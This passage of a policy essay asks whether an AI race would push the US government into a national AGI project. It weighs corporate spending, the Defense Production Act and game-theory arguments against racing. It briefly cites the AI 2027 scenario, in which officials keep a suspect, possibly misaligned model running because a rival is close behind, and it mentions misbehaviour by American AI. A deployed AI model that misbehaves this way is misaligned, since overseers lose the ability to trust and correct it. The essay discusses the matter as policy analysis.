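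The last step in the race scenarios, in which the government starts a directed project, is the weakest. Of the responses to a rival since 1957, only the Moon landing became such a project, and the atomic bomb is the obvious earlier example. In both cases, the government was the only customer, and no company was already ahead using its own money.

### Why AI is not like space

Private companies now have the engineers, the chips and the money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about 725 billion dollars of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That is about 145 times what the White House had announced for the Genesis Mission, a little over 5 billion dollars.

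The two sums measure different things. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and equipment that last for years, and the four companies' total includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres for ordinary cloud customers around the world. The Genesis figure mixes research awards with data and access to facilities, covers no clear period, and may include money that would have gone to research anyway. Even if only half of the companies' spending were for AI, and every Genesis dollar were new money spent in 2026, the companies would still spend more than 70 times as much.

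The Manhattan Project and Apollo are better comparisons. At its peak, each cost 0.4 percent of American gross domestic product, which would be about 100 billion dollars today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The partners in Stargate have promised to invest roughly that much each year, and the article describes Stargate as a step towards a Manhattan Project for AGI. Unlike the earlier projects, though, Stargate is not under state direction.

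A government that wanted to match the companies would have to spend more than Apollo's peak budget every year and compete with them for the same chips. The resources are also harder to gather than those for a bomb. Mark Beall, who worked on AI in the Pentagon, writes in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and leave radiation that others can detect, while AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which already exist in dozens of facilities around the world.

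Staff are another obstacle, since researchers who dislike a government project can resign, and many are not American. In *AI 2027*, though, fewer researchers are needed as AI takes over their work. When security checks force some of OpenBrain's staff out in 2027, the loss is only "somewhat costly". If AI does come to do most of the work, a government could direct a lab with a few dozen cooperative people and control of its data centres. Staffing is therefore a strong obstacle now, but it could weaken quickly.

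### Control without ownership

A government does not need to match private spending if it can direct the companies doing the spending. Aschenbrenner notes that Boeing built the B-29 bomber in the Second World War, and that developing it cost more than developing the atomic bomb. Boeing stayed private and later used lessons from its military aircraft to build the 707 airliner. A frontier lab could work for the Pentagon in the same way.

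In *AI 2027*, the US government relies mainly on contracts. OpenBrain accepts security rules, background checks and finally the joint committee, partly because it believes only the White House could stop it. A real contract dispute in February 2026 was much less friendly. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its Claude models. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might label it a "supply chain risk" or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, the newsletter ExoBrain (2026) reported on the day the deadline expired. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to the military and the second treats it as indispensable.

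Amodei answered with a public letter. Seven months later he signed the White House accord as head of an independent company, which still sets its own training schedule. The dispute was about how the military could use an existing model and had nothing to do with a Chinese advance. It shows that officials were willing to threaten a frontier lab with compulsion, an important part of the scenarios, but not that they wanted to direct its research.

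Licences give the government a veto over particular sales or releases. Washington required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, but not for American AI models. Testing frontier models and giving the government early access to them are voluntary under Trump's mid-2026 executive order, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A licence can stop a company from doing something, but is less useful for making it do something new.

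The Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, is the most forceful of the three tools. It lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense" and control how suppliers distribute materials, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which studies a single project under direct government control. The paper says such a project "may be possible" under the act. In *AI 2027*, the White House makes a contingency plan to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

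Courts might not allow that. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Moving data centres from one company to another looks more like that seizure than placing an order. Even a lawful order would be easier to apply to a finished product than to research, because an official can check whether a company has delivered its model but not whether its scientists are trying their hardest.

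A much larger shock could still remove these obstacles. None of the shocks in these cases killed large numbers of Americans, and Covid showed how fast Congress can spend when a danger does. So the cases are good evidence of how the government would respond to events like R1 or the Hugging Face attack, but weak evidence of how it would respond to an AI-made epidemic. They also suggest that the response depends on whom people blame, since a Soviet satellite led to calls for speed and misbehaviour by American AI led to calls for restraint. If an American model caused a disaster, Congress could halt AI development instead of speeding it up with a national project.

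### Arguments against a national project

Aschenbrenner argues for a national project mainly on security grounds. He thinks no private company can protect its models if stealing them becomes the top priority of Chinese intelligence. In his view, only the government can vet researchers thoroughly, monitor them and guard the data centres. He also thinks no chief executive should command what could be the most powerful weapon in the world. He trusts the courts and laws that already restrain the armed forces more than he trusts the boards of AI labs.

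The security argument supports government help but not necessarily a merger. In both of the Kokotajlo group's scenarios, intelligence staff guard private labs while the companies keep running the research.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) draw a different conclusion from the labs' poor security. They doubt that the first country to build AGI would keep a big enough lead to dominate the others. A rival could steal the leading model, or sabotage or bomb the data centres before the leader finished. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five protects against the strongest states.

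They also use game theory to compare the options. Each country either races or holds back, and its scores only rank the results, with higher scores for better ones.

| What the countries do | Score if racing pays | After adding the risks of a race | After also doubting that the winner dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
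| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first column of scores is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In the last column, racing brings no gain if the rival holds back. But if the rival races, racing still beats holding back by 1 to 0, so one cannot conclude from the scores alone that a country should hold back.

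The argument therefore depends on whether a country's choice influences its rival's. Suppose the rival has a 20 percent chance of racing if this country holds back and an 80 percent chance if it races. Holding back scores 2.4 on average and racing scores 1.4. If the rival has a 50 percent chance of racing whatever this country does, holding back scores 1.5 and racing scores 2. With these scores, holding back is better whenever the rival's chance of racing if this country holds back is less than two-thirds of its chance if this country races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing makes the rival much more likely to race, and do not take a position on what to do if the rival is certain to race anyway.

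Katzke and Futerman go further and call the situation a trust dilemma. They think a race for superintelligence is so dangerous that even a country racing alone would do worse than if both held back, so each would race only if it expected the other to. A country could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what it was building, could not find out about it, or believed they could win. They doubt a government could hide a project of this size, and they think this would help a treaty because inspectors could tell such a project apart from ordinary commercial AI.

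That advantage may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to reduce the need for huge data centres, which would make inspection and deterrence harder. They raise this objection against *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which proposes deterrence instead of a race. Under that plan, states would sabotage, hack or, as a last resort, bomb any project nearing superintelligence, and the threat would keep everyone from trying.

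A national project would be an obvious target under such a regime. Gathering its chips in one guarded place might protect them from hackers, as it does for China in *AI 2027*, but missiles would then be the main threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the threat of missile strikes the most dangerous form of deterrence, because a state could bomb a data centre by mistake and start a nuclear crisis.

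In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could strengthen strategic stability rather than undermine it.

### If the race is misread

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think the United States and China were in a race to AGI in 2025. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved between labs and countries, and companies gave away many leading models. China's travel restrictions have since weakened the evidence from researchers' movement. But if officials wrongly believe that the other side is racing, they may start a race, which would reward those who give up safety for speed.

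Washington has made this mistake before, with the missile gap and again with the Moon race.

In *AI 2027*, the committee keeps the suspect model running partly because DeepCent is only two months behind. The figure is correct in the story, but a false one would have had the same effect on the vote. Aschenbrenner describes officials facing a similar choice. They have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months after safety tests on a new model give unclear results and intelligence reports warn that China has stolen the previous one and is racing ahead. Public estimates of DeepSeek's lag in January 2025 differed by about six months, twice the delay in his example.
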